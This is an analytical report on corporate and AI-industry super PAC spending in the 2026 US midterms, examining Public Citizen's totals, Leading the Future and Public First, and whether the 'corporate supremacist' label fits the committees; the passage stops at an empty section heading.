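Public Citizen said the largest recipients of the money added in August were Win for America, MAGA Inc. and Americans for Prosperity, a group associated with the billionaire Koch brothers. In the same release, Public Citizen co-president Lisa Gilbert blamed a "massive influx of dark money," which was an error because the count excludes dark money.

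The October update added another $91 million, bringing the total to $737 million. That was four times the 2022 figure and 40 percent of the $1.8 billion that Public Citizen had counted since *Citizens United*. It was still the group's latest total in early December, but it can't be final because it leaves out contributions from the last days of the campaign and after. The breakdown by sector and the share for MAGA Inc. come from the press release carried in Common Dreams' *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms* (2026).

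Most of the money that came in after March was from outside the crypto, tech and betting industries. Companies in those three sectors added $97 million between the June and October totals, while everyone else added about $123 million, so the three sectors' share of the total fell from 57 to 53 percent. Americans for Prosperity, which was prominent in the August figures, fits this pattern because it doesn't belong to any of the three.

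Claypool predicted that other companies would copy crypto, and he said in the June press release that crypto companies had "shattered norms" in 2024 and that many others were following. Crypto gave more than $170 million of the $461 million in that cycle, which leaves at most $291 million for every other industry, including AI and betting. By June 2026, industries outside his three sectors had given $223 million, so there was no clear sign yet that they were giving more than before. By October they had given $346 million, at least 19 percent more than the 2024 figure. Companies in general were giving more, but giving from the three sectors grew much faster.

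In *The Corporate Spending Surge*, Public Citizen's Robert Weissman (2026) writes that most large companies held back from big disclosed contributions after *Citizens United*, probably because they saw risks, such as a candidate they opposed taking a harder line against them. If he is right, Fairshake's 2024 campaign mattered partly because it showed that a company could give openly without suffering for it. But five businesses accounted for 39 percent of the June total, which is some evidence against a general change in companies' attitudes.

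The updates also show that much of the money came early. Corporations gave $213 million in the second half of 2024, while the October 2026 update added only $91 million to the midyear total. Even if much more arrived in the final weeks, late giving seems to have been smaller than in 2024.

### Corporations and megadonors

Elon Musk had given at least $445 million to the 2026 midterms by the end of October, more than the $391 million from crypto, tech and betting companies combined, according to Democracy Now!'s *Las corporaciones han gastado 737 millones de dólares* (2026).

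Most of his money came late. *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026) put his contributions at $90 million in July. He then gave at least $276 million to help Republicans in the third quarter, according to Politico figures in Political Wire's *Three Megadonors Are Powering the GOP Spending Edge* (2026). That was more than all corporations combined added between Public Citizen's June and October totals.

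By mid-October, Musk, Yass and the shipping-supplies magnate Richard Uihlein had together given Republicans more than $600 million in federal contributions. Uihlein gave over $130 million of that and Yass over $105 million.

By March 1, billionaires had given $433 million, nearly 80 percent of it in support of Republicans. That was less than corporations had contributed by the end of the month. Claypool's report therefore came out when corporate money was unusually large relative to that of rich individuals. Corporate contributions were still growing in the autumn, but more slowly than those from rich individuals.

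Democracy Now! also reported that super PACs had disclosed $4.2 billion from 515 donors who each gave at least $1 million. The corporate total of $737 million equals about 18 percent of that sum, but the comparison is rough because some of the 515 donors are presumably companies and the corporate total includes contributions as small as $5,000. Still, corporations supplied only 6 percent of super PAC money between 2010 and mid-2019, so their share has very likely risen.

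Corporate money and the money of the very rich seem to have grown at similar rates since 2024. According to CBS News, ultra-wealthy donors put more than $3 billion into the 2024 elections, including over $290 million from Musk. Corporate contributions of $461 million were equal to about 15 percent of that total. Musk's giving then grew by roughly half and corporate giving by 60 percent. The 15 and 18 percent ratios are based on different definitions, so the small gap between them means little.

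The Brennan Center study *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet 2026) is consistent with Claypool on crypto and places it in a longer trend. Brunet compared the 40 largest midterm donors over the years since *Citizens United*. He found that they gave more money, and more of it to Republicans, with less transparency about its source. Crypto rose among these donors as older sectors such as organized labor dropped out. Labor's absence matters for interpreting the corporate surge, because unions can give to super PACs on the same terms as companies.

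Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) adds up FEC filings for 474 Senate and House races. Candidates raised $3.33 billion and outside groups spent $3.69 billion, for a total of about $7 billion. The outside groups spent $1.91 billion on the Republican side and $1.71 billion on the Democratic side. Their 25 largest individual donors gave at least $1.03 billion, 40 percent more than Public Citizen's October total for all corporations.

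Disclosed corporate contributions were equal to about a tenth of the money in the federal races. Claypool's warning of corporations drowning out "the voices of real voters" is more plausible for individual races than for the total, because the industry super PACs did not have to spread their money over all 474 races. Fairshake's $82.6 million in corporate contributions would come to only about $174,000 per race if spread evenly, but it could put many times that amount into a single primary.

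## The AI industry's part in the total

Big Tech and AI companies gave $60 million of the $517 million, or about 12 percent. Andreessen Horowitz gave $51.65 million of that, nearly all of it to Leading the Future. All other technology companies combined gave roughly $8 million, including $5 million from Tools for Humanity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together could therefore have given at most a few million dollars of the $517 million.

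The companies that build AI systems are therefore almost absent from the AI figure. Some of them, and some of the people who run them, put large sums into politics in ways that Claypool's method excludes.

### Leading the Future

Technology investors and executives launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the $100 million fund would back AI-friendly candidates in both parties. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists the first backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

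Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future. Moffatt was digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and is also a leader of Fairshake. Public Citizen cites a Wall Street Journal report that Brockman and OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, were involved in starting the group.

The group wants light regulation of AI and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. States have moved faster than Congress, with 38 enacting AI laws in 2025, according to *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (Moore, 2026). Two attempts in Congress to limit such laws failed that year because members of both parties opposed them, according to the Washington news site NOTUS (2026).

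AI companies argue that differing state rules could slow them down. Moffatt and Vlasto told NOTUS that leadership in AI will determine economic growth and national security, and that the group will help candidates who understand this. NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

Leading the Future collects most of the money and passes much of it to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It gave each $5 million in December 2025. By the end of June 2026 it had given each another $10 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), on top of $10 million it sent to political committees between January and March.

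The network's separate arms let it tailor its message to each party's voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democratic House candidate in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA." Another promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior."

The network also includes a dark money nonprofit, Build American AI. It may run ads that discuss a candidate's record on AI, and as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat," it only has to report its fundraising total to the Internal Revenue Service once a year. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, supports candidates who favor data centers and began running ads in mid-October, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker.

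### Where the $75.1 million came from

Leading the Future had received $75.1 million by the end of March 2026, in five contributions:

| Date | Contributor | Amount | In the corporate total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | A16Z Capital Management, LLC (Andreessen Horowitz) | $25 million | Yes |
| August 22, 2025 | Perplexity | $100,000 | Yes |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | No |
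| September 12, 2025 | Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | No |
| February 11, 2026 | A16Z Capital Management, LLC | $25 million | Yes |

Claypool counts two thirds of this money and leaves out the rest because the Brockmans gave as individuals.

The network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and by April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By then its super PACs had disclosed only about $76 million from outside donors, made up of the $75.1 million in the table, $500,000 from Conway to Think Big, and $250,000 from Lonsdale's company to American Mission.

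The other $64 million or so may have gone to Build American AI, or donors may have promised it but not yet paid it, and the filings can't show which.

White's tracker gives a combined figure of $80.8 million. That seems to count $5 million twice, once when Leading the Future received it and again when Leading the Future passed it to Think Big.

### Andreessen Horowitz or its founders?

Public Citizen attributes the $50 million to Andreessen Horowitz. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) attributes $25 million to each of the firm's co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other sources also disagree. NOTUS wrote that the two men had "personally" given the first $25 million, and Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) attributes the second $25 million to them. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*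 lists the whole sum under individual donations, while Follow the Crypto, another of White's trackers, lists it under the firm.

This affects the AI share a great deal, since the $517 million is supposed to contain only corporate money.

The committee's filings explain the discrepancy. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, with the note "see attribution below," and then $12.5 million each for Andreessen and Horowitz on the same date, with the note "partnership attribution." The committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 has the same three lines for the second $25 million.

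The lines for the founders are memo entries and add no new money. Leading the Future reported $50.1 million in contributions for 2025, exactly what the firm, the Brockmans and Perplexity gave in total. If the founders had given separately, the figure would have been $25 million higher.

Everyone is therefore describing the same $50 million. But the memo entries suggest that it was not legally corporate money. The FEC requires these entries when an LLC is treated as a partnership, so A16Z Capital Management presumably told Leading the Future that it counted as a partnership.

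When a partnership attributes a contribution to only some of its partners, the FEC also requires the money to come out of those partners' share of the profits. If A16Z Capital Management has other partners and followed this rule, Andreessen and Horowitz bore the whole cost.

Under the FEC's definitions, the press accounts that name the founders are more accurate than Public Citizen's statement that it counted contributions from "for-profit corporations." Without the $50 million, the Big Tech and AI figure falls to about $10 million, or 2 percent of a $467 million total.

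That share would understate AI's role, because the money came from a firm with large AI investments, and how the firm is taxed doesn't change its interest in regulation. Claypool's choice is reasonable for those reasons, but he has not applied it consistently.

The $44 million for Fairshake that Public Citizen treated as the founders' personal money in 2024 also came through the firm, under the name AH Capital Management, according to Fortune (2024). The apparent switch from personal to corporate giving may therefore be only a change in how Public Citizen classified the same kind of contribution.

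Claypool does not say whether his $461 million for the full 2024 cycle includes the $44 million. If it does not, counting the firm the same way in both cycles cuts the increase reported in June from 12 percent to 1 or 2 percent. By August the 2026 total had grown enough to be a record either way.

The firm and its two founders also gave to other recipients. Public Citizen cites a New York Times figure of $115.5 million for their combined giving, more than twice the $51.65 million that Claypool lists for the firm.

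### The Brockmans and OpenAI

The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc. That was about a quarter of the $102 million that the super PAC raised in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). The couple gave the two super PACs $50 million in total, none of which is counted in the $517 million. If they had given the money through a company, Claypool's AI figure would have been $110 million.

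OpenAI itself is not listed as a contributor in Leading the Future's filings through March. The company has said no outside group speaks for it, and Public Citizen notes that OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' political activities.

Legally, Brockman's contributions are his own. Lehane's reported role makes it harder to see the group as separate from OpenAI, because dealing with governments is part of his job there. If the Journal's account is right, a senior OpenAI official helped start a group that campaigns to voters on the company's main regulatory concern, even though the company gave it no disclosed money.

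OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been less enthusiastic about political money. Public Citizen quotes him saying he "would love to see money out of politics in general," and Stan reports that in October he said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Anthropic and Public First

Some AI money supports stricter rules. Public First, a rival network, started a few months after Leading the Future and backs candidates of both parties who favor AI regulation. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded it. The network's nonprofit, Public First Action, supports state AI safety rules and opposes a federal law that would override them.

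Public First Action set up three super PACs and, like its rival, has one arm for each party. One of the three, Jobs and Democracy PAC, supported Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a state AI safety law, in a Democratic House primary. Think Big was attacking him in the same race.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced $20 million for Public First Action in February 2026. By August its donations had reached $40 million. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

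Anthropic limited how Public First Action could use the money. Sledge writes that the company ruled out using it on elections. Moore gives a narrower account, in which Anthropic later said it had not intended its donations for federal election spending. He adds that this leaves the original source of the super PACs' money unclear.

Such a condition can keep Anthropic's dollars out of campaign ads, but if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

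Public Citizen writes that Anthropic's $20 million pledge "does not yet appear in FEC disclosures." It may never appear there or in Claypool's count, because the recipient, Public First Action, is a dark money group.

This makes his AI figure one-sided. White's trackers put spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million, including $37.6 million by Leading the Future's network. If the two figures date from about the same time, Public First and smaller groups spent around $41 million.

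Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen funded one of the smaller groups, You Can Push Back, which planned to spend $3.5 million supporting Bores. The camp that wants stronger rules seems to have spent about as much on federal races as Leading the Future did. But almost all the money Claypool counts for the AI sector's own super PACs belongs to Leading the Future, and he mentions the other camp in only one sentence.

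### Meta and the states

Meta pledged $65 million to influence state elections, more than all Big Tech and AI companies had contributed to federal super PACs and hybrid PACs by the end of March. In autumn 2025 it announced two groups for this purpose: a super PAC called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and the American Technology Excellence Project, a 527 organization (a type of political group named after a section of the tax code).

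Public Citizen says the money is meant to counter state lawmakers who support AI regulation. Meta also wants Congress to override state AI laws, according to Moore. If Congress does, Meta will have less reason to worry about who wins state races, but until then state legislatures are writing many of the rules.

Adding Meta's $65 million to the federal figures would bring Big Tech and AI to $125 million, or about 21 percent of the total. That comparison is unfair to the AI industry, however, because it includes state-level money for only one sector. The $65 million was also a pledge, and the groups may not have spent all of it.

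Pledges add to the uncertainty. Innovation Council Action, a Republican-focused nonprofit led by former Trump campaign official Taylor Budowich, said in March that it would spend more than $100 million. The group supports the Trump administration's deregulatory approach to AI.

### A wider count: $180 million

On September 29, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, a group that advocates tighter campaign finance rules, published a total three times as large as Public Citizen's. Its report, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, says the industry gave over $180 million ahead of the midterms.

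Its definition is wider in that it includes executives and investors as well as companies, and dark money groups as well as super PACs. But it covers only groups affiliated with the industry, so it would leave out the $25 million that the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc.

The contributions and pledges described above come close to the same figure:

| Money | Amount | In Public Citizen's total? |
|---|---|---|
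| Meta to its state groups | $65 million pledged | No, state-level |
| Andreessen Horowitz to Leading the Future | $50 million | Yes |
| Anthropic to Public First Action | $40 million | No, given to a nonprofit |
| The Brockmans to Leading the Future | $25 million | No, personal |
| Dario Amodei to Public First | $1 million | No, personal |
| Conway, Lonsdale's company and Perplexity to Leading the Future's network | $0.85 million | Perplexity's $100,000 only, for certain |
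| Total | about $182 million | |

The Campaign Legal Center may have calculated its number differently, but the close match suggests that the two groups largely agree on who gave what and differ over what to count.

The larger figure better shows how much money the AI industry and its leaders put into politics, but it is weaker evidence of a common agenda. The Campaign Legal Center describes the money as an effort to elect candidates who will advance the donors' preferred policies, but about $41 million of the sum in the table came from Anthropic and its chief executive, who support stronger rules than Leading the Future does. Anthropic said its $40 million was not for federal elections, so counting it as election money is debatable.

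### After March

The AI sector's disclosed corporate spending hardly grew after the June report. It was $62 million in August, when the total for all corporations had reached $646 million, so AI's share had fallen from 12 percent to just under 10 percent.

Public Citizen's October figure of $391 million covers crypto, tech and betting together. AI companies probably added little to it. After mid-October, White's tracker listed Leading the Future's receipts at $75.1 million, the same as at the end of March. If the AI figure stayed near $62 million, it was about 8 percent of the October total of $737 million.

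Leading the Future had little need for new contributions. It held $31.5 million at the end of June, after its transfers to Think Big and American Mission. According to Stan, the network finished the cycle with just over $20 million left, about a quarter of what its super PACs had disclosed receiving.

### Payments to Delaware companies

Political committees must also report whom they pay and for what. On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding this information (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

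According to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big reported paying more than $6.4 million, 96.8 percent of its disbursements, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission paid more than $4.1 million, 94.4 percent of its disbursements, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on ads. They are registered in Delaware and list mail centers as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

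The Campaign Legal Center argues that two unknown new companies could not have supplied such a wide range of campaign services themselves and must have hired established firms. It says federal law requires committees to name those firms when the company in between is a shell. It suggests the firms may have wanted to avoid being linked to an unpopular cause, or to a network that works for both parties. Its argument is an inference from the companies' records and would be much weaker if either company turned out to have staff who did the work.

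The sums grew over the summer and autumn. The Intercept reported on October 29 that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That is about four fifths of the $37.6 million in network spending listed in White's tracker. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

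These payments make it harder to find out who produced the ads and what each service cost, but they do not change the $517 million total. The FEC had too few commissioners to investigate when the complaint arrived.

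## What "corporate supremacist" means and whether it fits

Claypool uses "corporate supremacist" for super PACs that put their business backers' interests above either party or any candidate. Such a committee takes part in both Democratic and Republican primaries, and in general elections it will support or attack candidates of either party. He applies the label to Leading the Future, partly because it has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and to Fairshake and Win for America. He also writes that crypto companies, whose 2024 campaign he treats as the model, used their money "to discipline sitting lawmakers and candidates."

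Claypool gives no checklist, but his description contains four tests:

- One business sector supplies the money.
- The committee is loyal to neither party.
- It is active in both parties' primaries.
- It punishes opponents as well as rewarding friends.

Activity in both parties' primaries is probably the strongest sign that a group wants friends for its industry in both parties. If it only wanted Republicans to run Congress, it would have little reason to care which Democrat wins the nomination in a safe Democratic seat.

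Claypool sets no thresholds. For example, he doesn't say how much of the money must come from companies and how much may come from rich people in the same industry.

He does say the committees state their priorities explicitly, and he quotes a statement from each. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead both Fairshake and Leading the Future, said in 2025 that Fairshake wanted "to ensure that pro-crypto voices are heard in key races." Leading the Future describes its aim on its website as "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates." A spokesperson for Win for America told Axios that its backers "seek candidates who will thoughtfully approach regulation" and keep sports betting legal.

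These statements show little more than that each committee exists for one industry. None mentions a party or a primary, and the closest to a threat is Vlasto's description of Fairshake's strategy as "aggressive." The other tests depend on what the committees did.

Public Citizen's press release says these committees are "unlike most super PACs." The group's older research partly supports this. *A Majority of Super PACs Are Devoted to Just One Candidate* (2012) found that many single-candidate super PACs were founded by the candidate's friends, relatives or allies. But Public Citizen (2015) found that single-candidate and party-aligned groups accounted for 45 percent of spending by "unregulated groups" in 2014, so other kinds of groups spent most of the money.

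### The crypto campaign of 2024

Crypto companies had an unusually strong reason to go first. As Weissman explains, the Biden administration had concluded that core parts of their business broke existing law, which threatened the industry's survival. Their campaign combined a large fund, attacks on critics, support for allies in both parties and advertisements about subjects other than crypto.

By mid-2024 Fairshake had raised $202.9 million, a little over half of it directly from companies. Claypool considered the unspent money a threat in itself, and in August 2024 he compared it to "a corporate Death Star hovering over elections." His main example was Montana, where the industry pledged to spend on the Senate race without saying which side it would support. The Democratic incumbent, Jon Tester, had been skeptical of crypto but voted for a bill the industry wanted, and by late August Fairshake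 had announced no further plans for the state. Claypool took this as an implicit promise to leave cooperative candidates alone. Tester may have had other reasons for his vote, since he was seeking reelection in a state that Trump had won in 2020.

A former Coinbase employee described the strategy in similar terms. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) quotes the employee telling The New Yorker that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto and that the point was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection."

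Fairshake ran primary ads against two Democratic representatives, spending $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate race and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman in New York. For the general election, it promised $25 million to 18 House candidates, nine from each party. It also backed a Republican for the Senate in Ohio and two Democrats, in Arizona and Michigan, who had defied the Biden administration by voting to move authority over crypto from the Securities and Exchange Commission to another regulator.

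The Michigan race is some of the best evidence that Fairshake did not simply want Republicans to win. The Republican candidate, Mike Rogers, had dropped his earlier hostility to crypto, but according to White, Fairshake's network still spent more than $10 million supporting his opponent, Elissa Slotkin, who won.

Fairshake drew criticism for supporting both parties. Republicans accused it of betrayal, and the Democratic donor Ron Conway broke with it over Ohio, complaining of "selfish hidden agendas." A year later, Conway was among the first backers of Leading the Future.

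The industry got the result it wanted in 36 of the 42 primaries that crypto-backed super PACs had entered by August 2024. That record partly reflects the choice of races. In Massachusetts, a pro-crypto Republican was challenging Senator Elizabeth Warren, and White thinks Fairshake largely stayed out because it expected to lose and wanted to look powerful.

### Ads about something else

Voters who saw Fairshake's ads would hardly have known that a crypto group paid for them. The ads against Porter and Bowman made unflattering claims unrelated to crypto. Fairshake's affiliate for Republican primaries ran a $3 million campaign for Jim Justice, then governor of West Virginia, with an ad that also didn't mention crypto. Weissman lists border security, infrastructure and "leaders we deserve" among the usual subjects of ads by industry super PACs.

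Leading the Future did much the same in 2026. By May its Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent nearly $3.3 million on ads attacking Alex Bores. Moore reports that the ads made "virtually no mention of AI regulation."

Claypool infers that crypto has no mass following to appeal to, citing a Federal Reserve survey in which only about 7 percent of Americans held or used it in 2023. Another, more ordinary explanation is that campaigns talk about whatever wins the most votes, and few people choose a senator based on crypto policy.

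On either explanation, the ads influence who wins, while the industry tells politicians separately what it wants. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group launched by Coinbase, issues scorecards on candidates, and Leading the Future has begun issuing its own. Claypool can call the committees explicit about their purpose and also accuse them of hiding it because they are open about it with politicians and the press but keep it out of the ads voters see.

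A committee could meet all four tests in Claypool's definition while advertising openly about its industry. But leaving the industry out of the ads matters to his complaint that these groups drown out voters, because voters can't weigh an industry's demands if they never hear about them.

### Sherrod Brown's defeat

Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of crypto's main critics in Congress. He held several hearings on crypto's harm to consumers and its use in crime. In March 2024 Vlasto told The New York Times that Fairshake had not decided whether to support or oppose him. In August Fairshake pledged $12 million for his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, who had founded a company that put car titles on a blockchain. It spent $40.1 million on the race in total.

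Brown remained defiant and lost by just over 3.5 percentage points. Fairshake's Republican affiliate, Defend American Jobs, took credit in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024): "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." In an Associated Press interview carried by The Land, a Cleveland news site, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the race had shown that "it's politically unpopular to be anti-crypto."

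Armstrong's conclusion doesn't follow. The industry's ads rarely mentioned crypto, so Ohio voters had little chance to punish Brown for his views on it. He was also a Democrat in a state Trump had won in 2020, and Moreno attacked him over transgender athletes. Claypool had already described Brown as vulnerable in August, when Fairshake had pledged less than a third of what it eventually spent.

Forty million dollars may still have decided a race that close, but nobody can separate its effect from that of other factors. Weissman writes only that crypto spending "helped defeat" Brown, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

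The defeat could serve as a warning to other members of Congress even if the money had not caused it, as long as they believed that it might have. Strategists told Reuters that Brown became quieter and more conciliatory on crypto when he ran again in 2026, but crypto interests still spent $55 million against him, according to Davis-Diver (2026), in *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash*.

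### Six committees and four tests

The table applies the tests to the three committees Claypool labels and to three others that received large corporate contributions.

| Committee | One sector's money? | Loyal to neither party? | Active in both parties' primaries? | Punishes opponents? | Does the label fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Yes, crypto | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leading the Future | Yes, AI, but a third came from individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
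| Win for America | Yes, betting | Probably | Unclear; active in state races | Probably | Probably |
| Fellowship PAC | Yes, crypto | No, favors Republicans | No sign of it | No sign of it | No |
| Digital Freedom Fund | Yes, crypto | No, Republicans only | No | Unclear | No |
| MAGA Inc. | No | No, aligned with Trump | No sign of it | Unclear | No |

**Fairshake** fits the term best, because its spending is consistent with putting crypto first. It spent about $10 million each in Arizona and Michigan to support Democrats who were friendly to crypto, and a committee loyal to Republicans would not have spent that much to help defeat Rogers in Michigan. White calls Fairshake's nonpartisanship a "veneer", and the money in its largest Senate races did lean Republican, with $40.1 million spent on Moreno's race alone, but Moreno's opponent, Brown, was a leading critic of crypto.

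**Leading the Future** also works in both parties, although it wants a national AI framework in line with a Trump executive order. The attacks on Bores meet the punishment test. Reuters reported that groups backed by AI companies or their executives spent more than $23 million in June on two competing Democrats in a New York City district. Brendan Glavin, a director at OpenSecrets, told Reuters it was "basically two AI groups having it out with each other" and that the candidates were secondary. His description is close to Claypool's idea of a committee that puts an industry above any candidate.

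The word "corporate" fits Leading the Future less well, because the Brockmans gave a third of its money personally and the Andreessen Horowitz money may legally be the founders' own. All four people have a stake in AI, so the committee still meets the test of serving one sector. "AI-industry super PAC" would be a more accurate label.

Public First is a harder case for the definition because it also works in both parties with money from people in the AI industry. Claypool does not call it corporate supremacist, and it seems to differ from the groups he does label mostly in its goals. He could argue that a group seeking more regulation of its own donors is not putting their business first, though a competitor might reply that rules can favor the companies best prepared to follow them. It is also unclear whether Public First meets the funding test. Its nonprofit had raised $100 million by August,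 but a spokesman would not tell Reuters who the donors were apart from Anthropic.

**Win for America** is harder to judge because Claypool offers less evidence about it than about the other two committees and does not break down its candidates by party. Its backers' money was reaching state races mostly through two affiliates, American Conservative Fund and American Future, according to Reuters' *The New Kingmakers* (2026). That arrangement resembles Fairshake's, and spending in Pennsylvania after a push for higher betting taxes suggests a willingness to punish opponents.

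**Fellowship PAC and Digital Freedom Fund** fail the test of party neutrality, as Claypool implies by labeling both "Republican." Digital Freedom Fund promises to help achieve Trump's vision for crypto, and Moore describes Fellowship PAC as focused on Republicans. Neither had much power to threaten anyone at the end of March. Digital Freedom Fund held less than $1 million in cash because it had not yet sold the bitcoin the Winklevoss twins gave it, and Fellowship PAC held about $8 million.

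These two committees show that the definition is hard to apply, because it depends on motives and outsiders can only observe behavior. Someone may support Republicans because they seem better for crypto. Bitcoin Freedom PAC, a smaller committee, openly argues that protecting bitcoin requires beating Democrats. Its backers may care no more about the Republican Party than Fairshake's do, but they have a different view of which strategy will work.

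Claypool does not call MAGA Inc. "corporate supremacist," and Public Citizen contrasts super PACs of its kind with the new type. A casual reader could still think the label applies, because MAGA Inc. features prominently in a report about corporate supremacist super PACs.

### Is the type new?

Single-issue groups worked in both parties long before 2024. Sledge writes that people had expected the AI networks to succeed the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), whose super PAC has spent in both parties' primaries. The Campaign Legal Center compares the AI industry with oil and drug companies, which have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for decades.

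Fairshake had a predecessor even within crypto. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, disclosed more than $40 million in contributions for the 2022 midterms, mostly to support Democrats, and said he had secretly given Republicans about as much. According to Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* (2024), prosecutors alleged that he made illegal contributions to both parties to buy influence over crypto rules. They later dropped the campaign finance charge, and a court convicted him of fraud.

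Claypool conceded in 2024 that crypto "did not invent" the strategy of rewarding allies and threatening opponents. But he considered it new for an industry to raise so much directly from companies and openly use the fund to pressure lawmakers.

Claypool's figures support him on this. Of the $884 million in corporate contributions he counted since 2010, Republican-leaning groups received $609 million and Democratic-leaning groups received $145 million. Only $131 million went to groups that were independent or had no stated leaning. Fairshake and its affiliates had received nearly $114 million from corporations. If Claypool counted all of that in the last category, the other groups in it received a combined total of about $17 million in 14 years.

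The methods had been used before, but not with corporate money on this scale. The figures cover only disclosed contributions, though, so a trade association may have used the same approach with dark money.

### A loaded word

"Supremacist" is a term of condemnation that most Americans know from "white supremacist." Claypool never explains why he chose it. He could argue that it is literally accurate, because his definition covers committees that treat one industry's interests as supreme over party and candidate. He might add that a blander term would hide what he considers a danger to democracy.

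But the word "supremacist" adds a judgment without helping anyone decide which committees belong in the group. Claypool also uses neutral terms. He calls Fairshake, Leading the Future and Win for America "sector-focused" in his key findings, and elsewhere describes individual committees as "crypto-prioritizing" or "AI-prioritizing."

Republicans had already complained about a similar type of group in milder language. Their Senate campaign committee petitioned the Supreme Court against the limits on parties' coordinated spending, arguing that the limits had weakened the parties and encouraged "narrowly focused" super PACs, according to The Conference Board's *Policy Alert*. Public Citizen opposes lifting the limits, but both sides agree that such super PACs take power away from parties.

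### Ordinary interest-group politics?

Most interest groups want favorable policies and support candidates who promise them. Supporters of the new committees told Reuters that the money gives emerging industries a voice that other corporate interests have long had. On this view, a crypto company that funds Fairshake is doing what an oil company or a labor union does.

Claypool's best reply is that these committees rely on money instead of members. A union can ask thousands of workers to vote and knock on doors, while Fairshake got most of its money from three companies. He also argues that the committees' influence diverts attention from the public's concerns. He told Reuters that the time Congress spends on crypto rules leaves "less room for talk about what people really care about," such as cheaper groceries.

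The argument about members is only partly convincing. Seven percent of American adults is about 18 million people, more than belong to most interest groups, though owning some bitcoin doesn't mean agreeing with Coinbase. Fairshake's conduct is a stronger argument against it. It built up a fund that could ruin a candidate, left politicians guessing about how it would use the money, and told voters almost nothing about its aims. Many interest groups do one of these things, but few can do all of them with $200 million. There is much less evidence that Win for America has acted this way.

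### How news organizations used the phrase

News organizations reported Claypool's findings without adopting the label. Common Dreams, a progressive site that often carries Public Citizen's releases, put "corporate supremacist" in quotation marks. Sledge did the same in The Intercept and explained the term as a new kind of committee modeled on Fairshake. Reuters interviewed Claypool and reported the $517 million but left the phrase out, quoting his older "Death Star" comparison instead. The Daily Signal, a conservative site, republished the Reuters story.

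Public Citizen did not use the phrase consistently either. The phrase does not appear in the group's August 27 release, which refers to "the crypto playbook," or in Weissman's October essay on the same surge in corporate money.

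## What the money achieved in the 2026 elections

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. Crypto and AI super PACs had mostly backed Republicans in the competitive races that day, and most of those Republicans lost.

Claypool warned in June that corporate money was drowning out voters. If he was right, the effect should be clearest where companies spent the most. These super PACs spent the most on a race in Ohio, where voters elected the candidate the crypto industry had spent about $64 million trying to keep out. That result counts against his warning, but less than it first seems to, because the super PACs had already settled many of their races in the primaries and some of what they wanted didn't depend on who won.

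The most detailed evidence comes from Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. It covers only crypto and AI super PACs, so it can't show what betting companies achieved in state legislatures or what MAGA Inc.'s spending achieved. It also includes groups whose money is largely missing from Public Citizen's total, such as Public First.

### Sorting the races

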